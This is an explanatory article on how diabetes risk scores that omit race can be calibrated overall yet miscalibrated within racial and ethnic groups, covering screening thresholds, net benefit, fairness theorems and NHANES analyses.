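# Miscalibrated risk scores across racial and ethnic groups, and the over- and under-screening they cause

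## Risk scores, screening thresholds and calibration

A risk score is a formula that uses facts about a patient, such as age and weight, to estimate the probability that they have or will develop a disease. Doctors and health systems use these scores to offer a screening test to patients whose estimated risk is above a fixed cut-off. A score can be right on average for a whole population even though the same estimate corresponds to different disease rates in different racial and ethnic groups. For example, an estimated risk of 1.5% might correspond to a real rate of 2% in one group and 1% in another. With one cut-off for everybody, some people in the higher-risk group miss a test that would have helped them, and some in the lower-risk group get a test they do not need.

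Type 2 diabetes is a good example of the problem because it is common, ordinary blood tests detect it, and its prevalence among people of the same age and weight differs considerably between racial and ethnic groups.

### Who gets a diabetes test

In type 2 diabetes, the body responds poorly to insulin and cannot make enough of it to compensate, so glucose builds up in the blood. This often happens over years without symptoms, and damage can begin well before diagnosis. Diabetes is the leading cause of kidney failure and of new blindness among American adults. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that grades preventive services, estimated in its 2021 statement that 13% of US adults had diabetes. About a fifth of those with diabetes did not know they had it or did not report it. Roughly another third of adults had prediabetes, meaning glucose levels above normal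 but below the diabetic range.

Finding the disease early helps only if it leads to effective care. Across 23 trials, the Task Force's reviewers found that lifestyle programmes cut the risk of progressing from prediabetes to diabetes by about 22%. The direct evidence on screening is weaker. Two randomized trials compared screening with no screening and found no difference in deaths over about ten years, though that may have been too short to see one. From this evidence, the Task Force concluded with moderate certainty that screening has a moderate net benefit.

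Three blood tests can detect diabetes. HbA1c reflects average glucose over the past two to three months, and a result of 6.5% or more indicates diabetes. The cut-off for fasting plasma glucose is 126 mg/dL. The oral glucose tolerance test measures glucose two hours after a sugary drink, with a cut-off of 200 mg/dL. *Diagnosis and Classification of Diabetes* (American Diabetes Association Professional Practice Committee, 2025) requires two abnormal results to diagnose someone who has no clear signs of the disease. The tests do not identify exactly the same people, and the tolerance test finds more cases than the other two. Researchers still disagree about why average HbA1c differs between racial groups.

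*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes screening as an example of a decision without a fixed budget, because the United States could feasibly test every adult regularly. But patients may lose a morning's pay to get tested, and some healthy people get a false alarm and have to come back for a second test. For a person who is very unlikely to have diabetes, these drawbacks outweigh the expected benefit of testing.

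American guidelines therefore recommend diabetes screening only for some people. The Task Force recommends it for adults aged 35 to 70 with a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 25 or more. It says clinicians should consider screening earlier in groups with high rates of diabetes (American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian American, Black, Hispanic or Latino, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander people) and at a lower BMI in Asian Americans. These criteria date from 2021 and were still current in late 2026. The Task Force met that November to take up recommendations for the first time since March 2025. *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (AcademyHealth, 2026) lists the drafts on the agenda as cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression.

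The American Diabetes Association recommends testing more people. In its 2026 standards, it recommends testing everyone aged 35 or older, whatever their weight. Younger adults qualify if they have a BMI of at least 25 (23 for people of Asian ancestry) and at least one other risk factor, such as high blood pressure or a parent with diabetes. "High-risk race, ethnicity, and ancestry" is one of the listed risk factors, so a 28-year-old Latino man with a BMI of 26 qualifies, while a White man of the same age and build needs a different risk factor. Both bodies suggest retesting about three years after a normal result.

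The difference between the two sets of criteria can affect what patients pay, because most insurers must cover a service without a copay if the Task Force gives it an A or a B. Diabetes screening has a B, but only for people within the age and weight limits. The cardiologist Dhruv Kazi warned in Scientific American's *Diabetes Screening Standards in the U.S. Miss the Disease in Many People* (2022) that insurers may refuse to pay to screen anyone outside those limits.

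### From past data to a yes or no

An age-and-BMI rule is a crude risk score with two inputs and two possible outputs, and it implies a level of risk at which testing becomes worthwhile. Kazi, Rahul Aggarwal and their collaborators worked out that level from people who only just qualify, 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25. Scientific American reports that about 1.4% of White Americans in this group have blood glucose in the diabetic range. The share is about double among Hispanic Americans and higher still among Black and Asian Americans. The same rule therefore sets a risk cut-off near 1.4% for White patients and near 3% or above for the other three groups.

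The rule is also crude in ways unrelated to race. A 60-year-old with a BMI of 24 probably has a higher risk than a 35-year-old with a BMI of 25, because risk rises steeply with age, but only the 35-year-old qualifies. In a proper score, a high value on one input can make up for a low value on another.

To build one, a researcher needs records of many people whose inputs and disease status are both known. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues took theirs from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a federal survey that combines interviews with laboratory tests. They used the rounds from 2011 to 2018 and kept about 18,000 people who were 18 to 70 years old, not pregnant, and neither extremely thin nor extremely heavy. The next step is to choose a form for the score. Logistic regression is a common choice, and with age and BMI as inputs its simplest version looks like this:

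$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \cdot \text{age} + c \cdot \text{BMI}$$

Here p is the estimated risk. A computer searches for the values of a, b and c that bring the estimates as close as possible to the recorded outcomes for everyone in the data combined. A clinic can then enter a new patient's age and BMI and get a probability without using the original data.

A score's measured calibration depends on what the researcher counted as an outcome. In NHANES, the outcome label used to train and check a score can be a laboratory result. Many newer scores use hospital and clinic records instead. For example, the model in the American Diabetes Association's *Machine Learning Model Accurately Predicts Long-Term Risk of Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) uses electronic health records to find patients at high risk of developing the disease. If the label in such records is a diagnosis, a person with diabetes who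 has never been tested counts as healthy. Also, one kind of score estimates the chance that a patient has diabetes today, while the other estimates the chance of developing it in the years ahead, so a cut-off that suits one may not suit the other.

The screening threshold, written t below, turns an estimated risk into a decision. The rule is to offer the test if the estimated risk is at or above t, and not to offer it otherwise.

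### Where the threshold belongs

Suppose that testing a person who turns out to have diabetes brings a gain B, after subtracting the trouble of the test, and that testing a person who turns out not to have it brings a cost C. For a patient whose actual risk is p, the expected gain from a test is

$$pB - (1-p)C.$$

At low risk this is negative, and at high risk it is positive. The threshold belongs at the point where it is zero, because there the patient loses nothing either way. Setting the expression to zero gives

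$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{C}{B}.$$

The formula also works backwards, so anyone who picks a threshold is implicitly judging how bad a needless test is compared with how good it is to find a case. A threshold of 10% implies that a needless test is one-ninth as bad as finding a case is good. At 1.5%, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues adopt from Aggarwal's work, the ratio is about 1 to 66. That ratio seems defensible for a blood test, and it puts about 85% of the adults in their sample above the threshold for testing.

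The expected gain from testing can be rewritten as (B + C)(p − t), so the harm of a wrong decision grows with the distance between the patient's actual risk and the threshold. With a threshold of 1.5%, failing to test someone at 1.6% risk does very little harm on average, and failing to test someone at 5% does 35 times as much.

Net benefit applies the same exchange rate to a whole population, so that found cases and needless tests end up on one scale. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives the usual definition:

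$$NB(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

TP is the number of people above the threshold who have the disease, FP the number above it who do not, and n the total number of people. Suppose 1,000 people have risk scores above a threshold of 1.5%. If 20 of them have diabetes, the 980 unnecessary tests offset about 15 of the 20 cases found, leaving a net gain of about 5. If only 10 have it, there is a net loss of about 5. The net gain is zero exactly when the disease rate among the people tested equals the threshold. Hoessly proves that this holds in general, and also that leaving people below the threshold untested is better than testing everyone only if their disease rate is below the threshold.

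Hoessly warns that the calculation is arbitrary unless t comes from real harms and benefits. Using a single threshold also assumes that B and C are the same for everyone, which may not be true. Kazi notes that Black people with diabetes are more than twice as likely as White people with diabetes to end up on dialysis. If earlier treatment would prevent much of that, finding a case is worth more among Black people, and the point of indifference differs between the groups.

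### Race and ethnicity in the data

In health data, people usually report their own race and ethnicity by choosing from a short list on a form. These social categories correlate with ancestry, living conditions and access to care, but do not measure them. The Task Force gives diabetes rates of 14.7% for American Indian and Alaska Native people, 12.5% for Hispanic, 11.7% for Black, 9.2% for Asian and 7.5% for White people, and connects the differences with income, food and surroundings. In its reply to public comments, it goes further and attributes them to social rather than biological factors. This fits poorly with its remark in the same statement that body composition may explain the higher rate in Asian people, who tend to carry more fat at a given BMI. The American Diabetes Association's committee warns against using race or ancestry as a stand-in for poorly understood genetic differences.

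A risk score can account for part of these differences through its other inputs. If one group has more diabetes only because its members are heavier, a score that includes BMI already reflects that. Miscalibration comes from the differences that remain among people with the same inputs. For example, the overall diabetes rate among Asian Americans is not far above that of White Americans, but at age 35 and a BMI of 25, it is more than double the rate for White Americans.

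### Calibration, and how to read it off a plot

Checking a score means comparing two numbers. The estimated risk is what the score gives a patient. The observed rate is the share of patients with that estimate who are recorded as having the disease. A score is calibrated overall if the two agree at every level, so that among all patients with an estimate of s, a share s have the disease. It is calibrated within groups if the same holds separately in each racial or ethnic group. In symbols, with Y = 1 for disease, S for the estimate and G for the group, the two conditions are

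$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s \quad\text{and}\quad P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\, G=g) = s \ \text{ for every } g.$$

The expected-to-observed ratio is a quicker check: the number of cases the score predicts divided by the number recorded. If the estimates for a group add up to 150 cases and 200 people have the disease, the ratio is 0.75 and the score underestimates risk in that group. A ratio above 1 means the score overestimates risk. The ratio is easy to report but can easily mislead, because estimates that are too low for younger people and too high for older people can cancel out and give a ratio of 1.

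Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, measures how well a score ranks people with the disease above people without it. Researchers usually report it as the probability that a randomly chosen person with the disease has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person without it. Because discrimination depends only on the order of the estimates, halving every estimate would leave it unchanged, but a threshold of 1.5% would then exclude everyone whose original estimate was below 3%. A score with good discrimination can therefore still select the wrong people at a fixed threshold.

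A calibration plot compares estimated risk, on the horizontal axis, with the observed rate of disease, on the vertical axis. The researcher sorts patients into bands by estimated risk and plots one point for each band. If the score is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that more patients had the disease than the score predicted, and a point below it means that fewer did. Plotting a separate line for each group can reveal errors that would average out in a single line for all patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues drew such a plot for a score that used age and BMI but not race. The lines for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients ran above the diagonal, and the line for White patients ran below it.

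These points are noisy, especially at low risks. A band of 1,000 people with a true rate of 1.5% should contain 15 cases, but it could easily contain 8 or 22 by chance. Unless the survey is large, a gap of half a percentage point between two groups near a diabetes threshold could be real or due to chance.

A vertical and a horizontal line, both drawn at the threshold, divide the plot into four parts that show how miscalibration affects decisions. In the lower left and upper right, the estimate and the observed rate fall on the same side of the threshold, so the decision is correct even if the estimate is very inaccurate. For example, a patient with an estimated risk of 8% and an actual risk of 12% gets the test whichever figure is used.

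Patients in the upper left are under-screened, meaning they are not offered a test although their actual risk is above the threshold. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give the example of a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5. The score without race estimates this patient's diabetes risk at about 1.15%, below a threshold of 1.5%, but the observed rate among Asian patients with that estimate is close to 2%. Patients in the lower right are over-screened, meaning they are offered a test although their actual risk is below the threshold. A 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 has an estimated risk of 1.9%, but about 1.3% of similar White patients have diabetes.

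Under-screening in this sense is different from missing a case. Among patients whose actual risk is 1%, one in a hundred has diabetes, and a 1.5% threshold leaves that person untested even with perfect estimates. Using that threshold means missing such cases to spare the other 99 patients a test. No one can observe a single patient's actual risk directly. The closest substitute is the observed rate among similar patients, which depends on the characteristics used to judge similarity, such as age and BMI alone or race and family history as well.

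## Statistical theory: right overall, wrong within each group

If diabetes rates differ between groups at the same age and BMI, no single estimate can be right for every group. The best single estimate is the diabetes rate among everyone with that age and BMI. With two groups, it lies between their rates, closer to the rate of whichever group has more of these people.

### A race-unaware estimate is an average of group risks

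Write r(x) for the share of people with inputs x who have the disease, and r(x, g) for the same share among members of group g. P(g | x) is the fraction of people with inputs x who belong to group g. Sorting these people by group and adding up the cases gives

$$r(x) = \sum_g P(g\mid x)\, r(x,g).$$

A race-unaware score cannot do better than r(x), even with unlimited data and a perfect fit, because x is its only input.

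People reach the same estimate by different routes, one by being old and another by being heavy, but the averaging works the same way for everybody who shares an estimate s. If the score is calibrated overall, the disease rate among these people is s, so

$$\sum_g P(g\mid s)\,\big[P(Y=1\mid S=s,\,G=g) - s\big] = 0.$$

The bracket is the error for group g at that estimate. It is positive where the score underestimates the group's risk and negative where it overestimates it. The errors, weighted by group share, sum to zero, so a score that is calibrated overall but too low for one group must be too high for some other group at the same estimate.

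With two groups, the errors are in inverse proportion to the groups' sizes. If 95% of the people with some estimate are White and 5% are Asian, the error for the Asian patients is 19 times the error for the White patients. A calibration plot for such a population mostly shows how well the score fits White people. (With three or more groups, a small group's rate may happen to fall right on the average, but overall calibration does nothing to bring that about.)

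The numbers in this table are invented. They describe 20,000 people, half with an estimated diabetes risk of 1.2% and half with 1.8%. The screening threshold is 1.5%.

| Estimated risk | Group | People | With diabetes | Observed rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | White | 7,500 | 75 | 1.0% | No test, correctly |
| 1.2% | Asian | 2,500 | 45 | 1.8% | No test: under-screening |
| 1.8% | White | 8,000 | 112 | 1.4% | Test: over-screening |
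| 1.8% | Asian | 2,000 | 68 | 3.4% | Test, correctly |

Both estimates are exactly right overall, with 120 cases among the first 10,000 people and 180 among the second 10,000. But 10,500 of the 20,000 people get the wrong decision, which can only be discovered by splitting the data by group. The expected-to-observed ratio is 0.58 for the Asian people and 1.25 for the White people.

Most of the wrong decisions concern White people. However, the over-screened White people are only 0.1 percentage points below the threshold, while the under-screened Asian people are 0.3 points above it, so the average wrong decision harms an Asian person three times as much. In total, the two kinds of error do about the same amount of harm.

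A score that gave each group its own rate would lead to 4,500 tests instead of 10,000, all of them for Asian people. It would find 113 cases instead of 180, but 5,433 fewer people without diabetes would be tested. A 1.5% threshold implies that finding one case is worth testing about 66 people without diabetes, so avoiding those 5,433 tests is worth roughly 83 cases, more than the 67 lost. Anyone who would still rather find the 67 cases in effect thinks 1.5% is too high, and should want a lower threshold for everybody. At a threshold of 0.9%, the problem would disappear from this example, because all 20,000 people would be tested under either score.

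### When the gap closes

The gap between groups disappears when disease is statistically independent of group among people with the same estimate. A doctor would then learn nothing more about the risk of a patient with an estimate of 1.2% from knowing that the patient is Asian. Statisticians call this property sufficiency. It is slightly weaker than calibration within groups, because a score that was double everyone's true risk could also have it. If a score has sufficiency and is calibrated overall, it is also calibrated within groups.

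Sufficiency can arise in two ways. The inputs may account for the whole difference in risk between groups, so that r(x, g) is the same in every group. Or the inputs may identify the group. If people from different groups never have the same inputs, each average includes only one group and equals that group's r(x, g).

Most real inputs fall somewhere in between. Suppose the estimate for the 10,000 people at 1.2% also used an input such as neighbourhood, which is linked to diabetes only through group. If 2,000 of the Asian people and 500 of the White people live in one set of neighbourhoods and everyone else lives in the other, the estimate rises to 1.64% in the first set, above the threshold, and falls to 1.05% in the second. The 2,000 Asian people in the first set now get the test they should have, and the 500 White people there get a test they do not need. The other 500 Asian people still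 miss the test, and their estimates are now 0.75 percentage points too low instead of 0.6. Inputs that predict group reduce the problem overall, but they can make it worse for people who live where few members of their own group do.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove a general version of this. "Unconstrained learning" means choosing the score that minimises average prediction error, with no extra requirement about groups, and it is how people build most risk scores. Let L be the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, and L* the same quantity for an ideal score that uses both the inputs and the group. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's estimate and the observed rate among members of that person's group who have the same estimate. The theorem bounds it for the whole population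 and for a single group g:

$$\text{gap} \le 4\sqrt{L - L^*}, \qquad \text{gap}_g \le 2\sqrt{\frac{L-L^*}{P(g)}}.$$

A score whose loss is close to ideal is therefore close to calibrated in every group, even though its developers did not aim for that. The guarantee is weaker for small groups because of the division by P(g). The bound is five times as loose for a group that makes up 4% of the population as for one that makes up nearly all of it.

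The excess loss L − L* has three parts. One is the error from fitting the score to a finite sample, and one comes from the limits of the chosen formula. The remaining part is the variation in risk between groups among people with the same inputs. With two groups and a share q of people in one of them, this part equals

$$q(1-q)\,\big[r(x,1)-r(x,2)\big]^2,$$

averaged over all inputs. It is zero if the two risks are equal or if the inputs reveal the group. More data will eventually remove the fitting error, and a more flexible formula will remove the second part. Neither does anything about the third.

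Liu and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on a standard dataset of 48,842 people, using 14 features to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out the group variable made calibration by race and gender only slightly worse, and the groups' uncertainty bands still overlapped at every tenth of the score. The departure from sufficiency shrank as they added training examples and features.

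This offers little reassurance for diabetes. A score based on age and BMI uses only two features, and neither reveals much about race. The theorem's bound is also loose relative to a screening threshold of 1.5%. For the 10,000 people at 1.2% in the invented example, the excess loss is only 0.000012, but the theorem still allows an average gap of up to 1.4 percentage points, nearly as large as the threshold itself. The true average gap is 0.3 points, which is within the bound. A 1.4-point gap would hardly matter when predicting whether someone has a 40% chance of a high income.

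### Other causes of error within groups

Omitting race is only one reason a score can be wrong within groups. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, list a poorly specified model, sparse data, a shift in the population, and biased sampling as other causes. Adding race to the inputs helps with only some of these problems.

The invented example can also show the effect of biased sampling. If the training data had included only 500 of the 2,500 Asian people who should get an estimate of 1.2%, the fitted estimate would have been 1.05%. In the clinic, this is 0.05 percentage points too high for White patients and 0.75 points too low for Asian patients, and these errors no longer cancel when the groups are in their real proportions. This gives a rough test for telling the causes apart. Omitting race alone leaves the errors balanced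 at each estimate, so if they are out of balance by more than chance would explain, something else is wrong as well.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out a tension in the usual advice to collect representative data and leave race out. If race added no information about risk, a large enough sample of White men could in principle yield an accurate score for everyone. Representative data matter most when race does add information, which is also when leaving it out is harmful. Their example of a narrow sample is the Ohio Risk Assessment System, a pretrial tool that was developed using data on 452 Ohio defendants and then adopted by courts across the country.

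A small group can also suffer from plain lack of data. Liu and colleagues construct cases in which the calibration gap shrinks no faster than

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{pn}},$$

where n is the size of the training sample and p the share of the smallest group. By that formula a group that makes up 5% of the sample needs a total sample 20 times as large to reach the accuracy that a group making up all of it would have. In these constructed cases the inputs do reveal the group, so omission has nothing to do with it. They are worst cases, and a simple formula with few inputs may do much better.

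Scores can also become miscalibrated over time. A score fitted to surveys from the 2010s will underestimate everybody's risk if diabetes has since become more common. If the rise was steeper in one group, even a race-aware score will now be further off for that group. Correcting this requires newer data, because a race term fitted to the old surveys reflects the old differences between groups.

A subtler cause is a predictor that means different things in different groups. BMI is one, because body composition differs between groups, as mentioned earlier. Family history may be another. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* attributes part of the miscalibration in a race-unaware score to family histories that were more likely to be incomplete for Black participants, though its analysis also allows for risk factors the score omits.

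Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend handling such predictors by adding group to the model or by fitting a separate model for each group. Adding one term per group to a logistic regression corrects less than fitting separate models, because it moves all of a group's estimates up or down together. In the training data, this makes the predicted number of cases match the recorded number in each group, so the expected-to-observed ratio is exactly 1. But if risk rises faster with BMI in one group than in another, the estimates will still be too high at one end and too low at the other. Correcting this requires a separate BMI coefficient for each group and enough data to estimate it. Both methods also assume that the outcome label is accurate. If it is faulty in one group, the model will reproduce the fault.

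An accurate score can look miscalibrated if treatment changes the outcomes it is checked against. Neher and Wolfson describe how this happens when doctors use a score to decide whom to treat. Effective treatment prevents some of the predicted cases, so the observed rate falls below the estimate and the score looks too high. If one group gets more of the treatment, the score will look worse in that group for a reason unrelated to its accuracy. They propose comparing estimates with the outcomes patients would have had without treatment. Researchers can't observe these outcomes in treated patients, so they have to estimate them from similar untreated patients. The problem matters much more for scores that predict future diabetes than for scores that estimate whether a patient has it today.

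### One cut-off, different thresholds

In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) gives a reason to regard miscalibration as unfair as well as inaccurate. His example is COMPAS, a commercial score from 1 to 10 that American judges use to assess how likely a defendant is to be rearrested. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for White defendants but 60% for Black defendants, and judges who did not know this detained everyone with an 8 or more. Among defendants with an 8, a Black defendant would have a 40% chance of being detained needlessly, and a White defendant 20%. The effect would be the same as using accurate scores and openly detaining Black defendants from 6 upwards and White defendants from 8 upwards, a policy that few people would defend.

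The same argument applies to screening, except that patients usually benefit from being above the cut-off. Judging by the Asian and White patients in the previous section, a single cut-off of 1.5% on the race-unaware diabetes score works like a threshold above 2% for Asian patients and below 1.3% for White patients. A threshold of 2% implies that finding one case is worth 49 needless tests, and a threshold of 1.3% implies that it is worth about 76. A clinic using this cut-off therefore acts as if finding diabetes in an Asian patient were worth less than two-thirds as much as finding it in a White patient, though presumably nobody there believes that.

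Long adds that miscalibration is unfair in this way only if the costs and benefits are similar enough across groups for a single threshold to be right. Where they differ, a miscalibrated score might happen to produce the separate thresholds that the groups need. Long calls this a mere coincidence, and the diabetes case suggests that it is not reliable. Kazi's point about dialysis supports a lower threshold for Black patients, but the race-unaware score in effect gives them a higher one.

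The reasoning in Long's example also applies to any other informative input that a score omits. A score without family history in effect sets a higher threshold for people whose parents had diabetes, yet few people would call that discrimination. Race must therefore be different for a reason outside the arithmetic, such as the history of unequal treatment or the possibility that the same people lose out each time a score omits race.

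### What calibration within groups leaves open

A risk score can be calibrated within each group and still be used to discriminate. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants without saying so. Suppose that Black and White applicants from the same zip code default equally often, and that Black applicants tend to live in zip codes with high default rates. The bank bases its score on zip code alone and ignores income and credit history. The score is calibrated for both groups, since applicants with the same score default equally often whatever their race. Yet the bank can use it to refuse nearly all Black applicants, including many it would have accepted had it looked at their finances. The scheme resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A designer who accidentally leaves out important predictors can produce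 the same result.

The trick works because averaging preserves calibration. If a designer gives a mix of low-risk and high-risk members of a group the average of their risks, the estimate is still right on average for those people. Liu and colleagues mention the extreme case, a score that gives everyone the rate of their own group. For diabetes, using the Task Force's figures, every White adult would get 7.5%, every Asian adult 9.2% and every Black adult 11.7%. That score would be calibrated within groups, but at a threshold of 1.5% it would send every adult for a test, and at 8% it would send all Asian and Black adults and no White adults, whatever their age or weight.

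Anyone checking a score needs to know how well it separates higher-risk from lower-risk people within each group, as well as whether it is calibrated. A score calibrated by race may still be miscalibrated by sex, income or any other division. Multicalibration methods aim to calibrate a score for many overlapping groups at once.

Coarse categories can also make an accurate score look miscalibrated. Many tools report only "low", "medium" or "high" risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that even if the underlying probabilities are accurate, these categories will usually not be calibrated across groups, because one group's members may be mostly near the top of a category and another's near the bottom. Wide bands on a calibration plot cause the same problem. If a band runs from 1% to 3%, with most of its Asian patients near 3% and most of its White patients near 1%, diabetes will be more common among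 the Asian patients even if the score is perfect. Part of the gap between two groups' lines on such a plot can therefore come from the width of the bands. Comparing each group's observed rate with its average estimate within the band removes most of this effect.

### Equal error rates and equal screening rates

Fairness could also mean that error rates do not depend on race. The chance that a score misses someone who has diabetes would be the same for every race, and so would the chance that a healthy person gets a needless test. Two theorems show that this goal generally conflicts with calibration.

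Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions. The score is calibrated within groups, people with the disease have the same average estimate in each group, and so do people without it. They prove that a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the disease is equally common in both groups. The proof is short. Let p be the disease rate in a group, a the average estimate among its members with the disease, and b the average among those without it. Calibration makes the group's average estimate equal to its disease rate:

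$$pa + (1-p)b = p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{b}{1-a}.$$

If a and b are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the disease rates must be equal. The only exception is a score that is never wrong, for which a = 1 and b = 0 and the division is impossible. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal disease rates.

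Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, obtains a similar result for yes-or-no decisions. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the disease who are above the threshold, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with it who are below. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people above the threshold who have the disease. These are tied together by

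$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same predictive value but different disease rates, their two error rates cannot both be equal.

Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who were not rearrested, the score had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of White defendants as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of White defendants as lower risk. The score's developer replied that its predictions were equally reliable for both races. About 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants were rearrested. With these figures, Chouldechova's equation gives predictive values of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for White defendants, so the two sides were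 largely calculating different ratios from the same data.

In diabetes screening, selection rates and false negative rates also differ between groups, even when the risk score is accurate and everyone faces the same threshold. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues fitted a race-aware score to age, BMI and race or ethnicity, which removed the systematic errors of the race-unaware score. With a 1.5% threshold, it selects 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients. The false negative rate is 1.7% for White patients and below 0.1% for Asian patients.

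In the analysis by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, keeping the overall share of patients tested at 85% but making it the same in every group would mean testing White patients from a risk of about 1% and Asian patients only from about 2.5%. Roughly 9% of White patients would then be tested even though they can expect the test to leave them worse off, and 8% of patients in the Asian group, which has more diabetes, would lose a test they can expect to benefit from. Equalising false negative rates instead, at 0.7% in both groups, would require nearly the same thresholds, 0.9% for White patients and 2.5% for Asian patients.

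The rates differ because the groups have different distributions of risk. More White patients have risks close to or below 1.5%, so more of their cases fall below the threshold. Whether a rule holds everyone to the same standard depends on what happens at the threshold, or margin, but error rates depend mostly on people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. To illustrate it with the COMPAS data, Corbett-Davies and Goel made the risk estimates for Black defendants steadily worse by blending low-risk and high-risk people together. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell to the level for White defendants only when the estimates were hardly better than guessing, ranking a reoffender above a non-reoffender 57% of the time, down from 76%.

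Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, measure departure from a single standard as the share of people whose decision differs from the one their true risk would justify. For screening, this is the under-screened plus the over-screened, or 52.5% in the invented example above. In both simulated and real datasets, enforcing equal group rates more strictly often increased this share. They also prove that a highly accurate classifier must have a low share of such decisions, but only within a margin equal to the average distance between each person's risk and the ideal decision, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. This makes the result of little use for diabetes, because the distance is 0.97 for a patient with a 3% risk who should get a test. Accuracy, which here counts how often "test" coincides with "has diabetes", is the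 wrong measure of success when a good policy tests 85% of adults to find the minority who have the disease.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat equal average scores for people with the same outcome as a natural requirement, but decline to say which condition should give way. Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not in themselves unfair, using the example of a teacher who grades two classes by one rubric. In each class, one in five of the Bs should have been an A. The first class has 20 papers that deserve an A and gets 10 Bs, so 2 of the 20 deserving students (10%) wrongly get a B. The second class has 10 papers that deserve an A and gets 20 Bs, so 4 of the 10 deserving students (40%) wrongly get a B. In Long's view, those four students can complain about the mistake but not about how their class was treated, because the teacher graded every paper by the same standard and a B was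 equally reliable in both classes.

This seems right for diabetes screening, where equal rates would lead to worse decisions for both groups. The journal version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) concludes more generally that policies that satisfy the popular formal definitions of fairness, including those that restrict the use of race, are typically worse than some available alternative on every goal the policymaker cares about.

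The argument for a single threshold assumes that a given error is equally harmful in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that it also requires enough resources to act on every estimate above the threshold, which is not a problem for diabetes tests, and that it works poorly where a decision about one person strongly affects others.

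## Comparing the same model with and without race

The most direct way to measure these errors for a real disease is to fit the same model twice to the same records, once without race and ethnicity and once with them. The outcome label and the other inputs stay the same, so any difference between the two sets of estimates comes from the race variable. Researchers have done this for diabetes, breast cancer and colorectal cancer, and the group hurt by leaving race out varies with the disease.

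### Diabetes in the NHANES survey

Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, fitted the model with and without race to the NHANES sample that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used, again with age and BMI as the other inputs. Among people with a race-unaware estimate of 1%, about 1% had diabetes overall, but the rate among Asian patients was about 2%. White patients with a race-unaware estimate of 2% had a rate just under 1.5%. The race-unaware model also underestimated risk for Black and Hispanic patients. According to Coots and colleagues, about a million Asian American adults would get a race-unaware estimate of 1%, which implies 10,000 cases of diabetes, but the survey data suggest about 20,000.

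Chohlas-Wood and colleagues report slightly different rates from the same survey. At an estimated risk of 1%, about 1.6% of Asian patients and 0.5% of White patients have diabetes. With a threshold of 1.5%, it matters whether the Asian rate is 1.6% or 2%, because at 1.6% a test is barely worth having. The survey is too small to settle this. About 85% of the adults are above the threshold, and the roughly 2,700 below it include at most about 40 people with diabetes, split among all the groups. It is much more certain that a gap exists than how large it is near the threshold, because the gap runs in the same direction across the whole range of estimates.

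The first section used a 30-year-old Asian patient and a 40-year-old White patient as examples. The observed rates for similar patients are about 2% and 1.3%, respectively, but the race-unaware score ranks the White patient higher because that patient is ten years older. Adding race moves the Asian patient's score above the 1.5% screening threshold and the White patient's below it, which reverses both decisions.

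At the trade-off between found cases and unnecessary tests implied by a 1.5% threshold, leaving 1,000 patients like the Asian patient untested loses a net benefit equal to about five found cases. Testing 1,000 patients like the White patient causes a net loss equal to about two. Among American guidelines, the Task Force's criteria exclude both patients from testing, which is right only for the White patient. The American Diabetes Association's criteria make the same two errors as the race-unaware score, because they include the White patient, who is 40, on age alone and exclude the Asian patient, who is 30 and has a BMI below 23.

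In the whole sample, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a worthwhile test under the race-unaware score, and about 9% of White patients get an unneeded one. Leaving race out lowers the share tested from 93% to about 79% for Asian patients and raises it from 76% to about 85% for White patients. The share tested is then smaller for Asian patients than for White patients, probably because Asian adults have lower BMIs on average, even though an Asian patient is more likely to have diabetes than a White patient of the same age and BMI.

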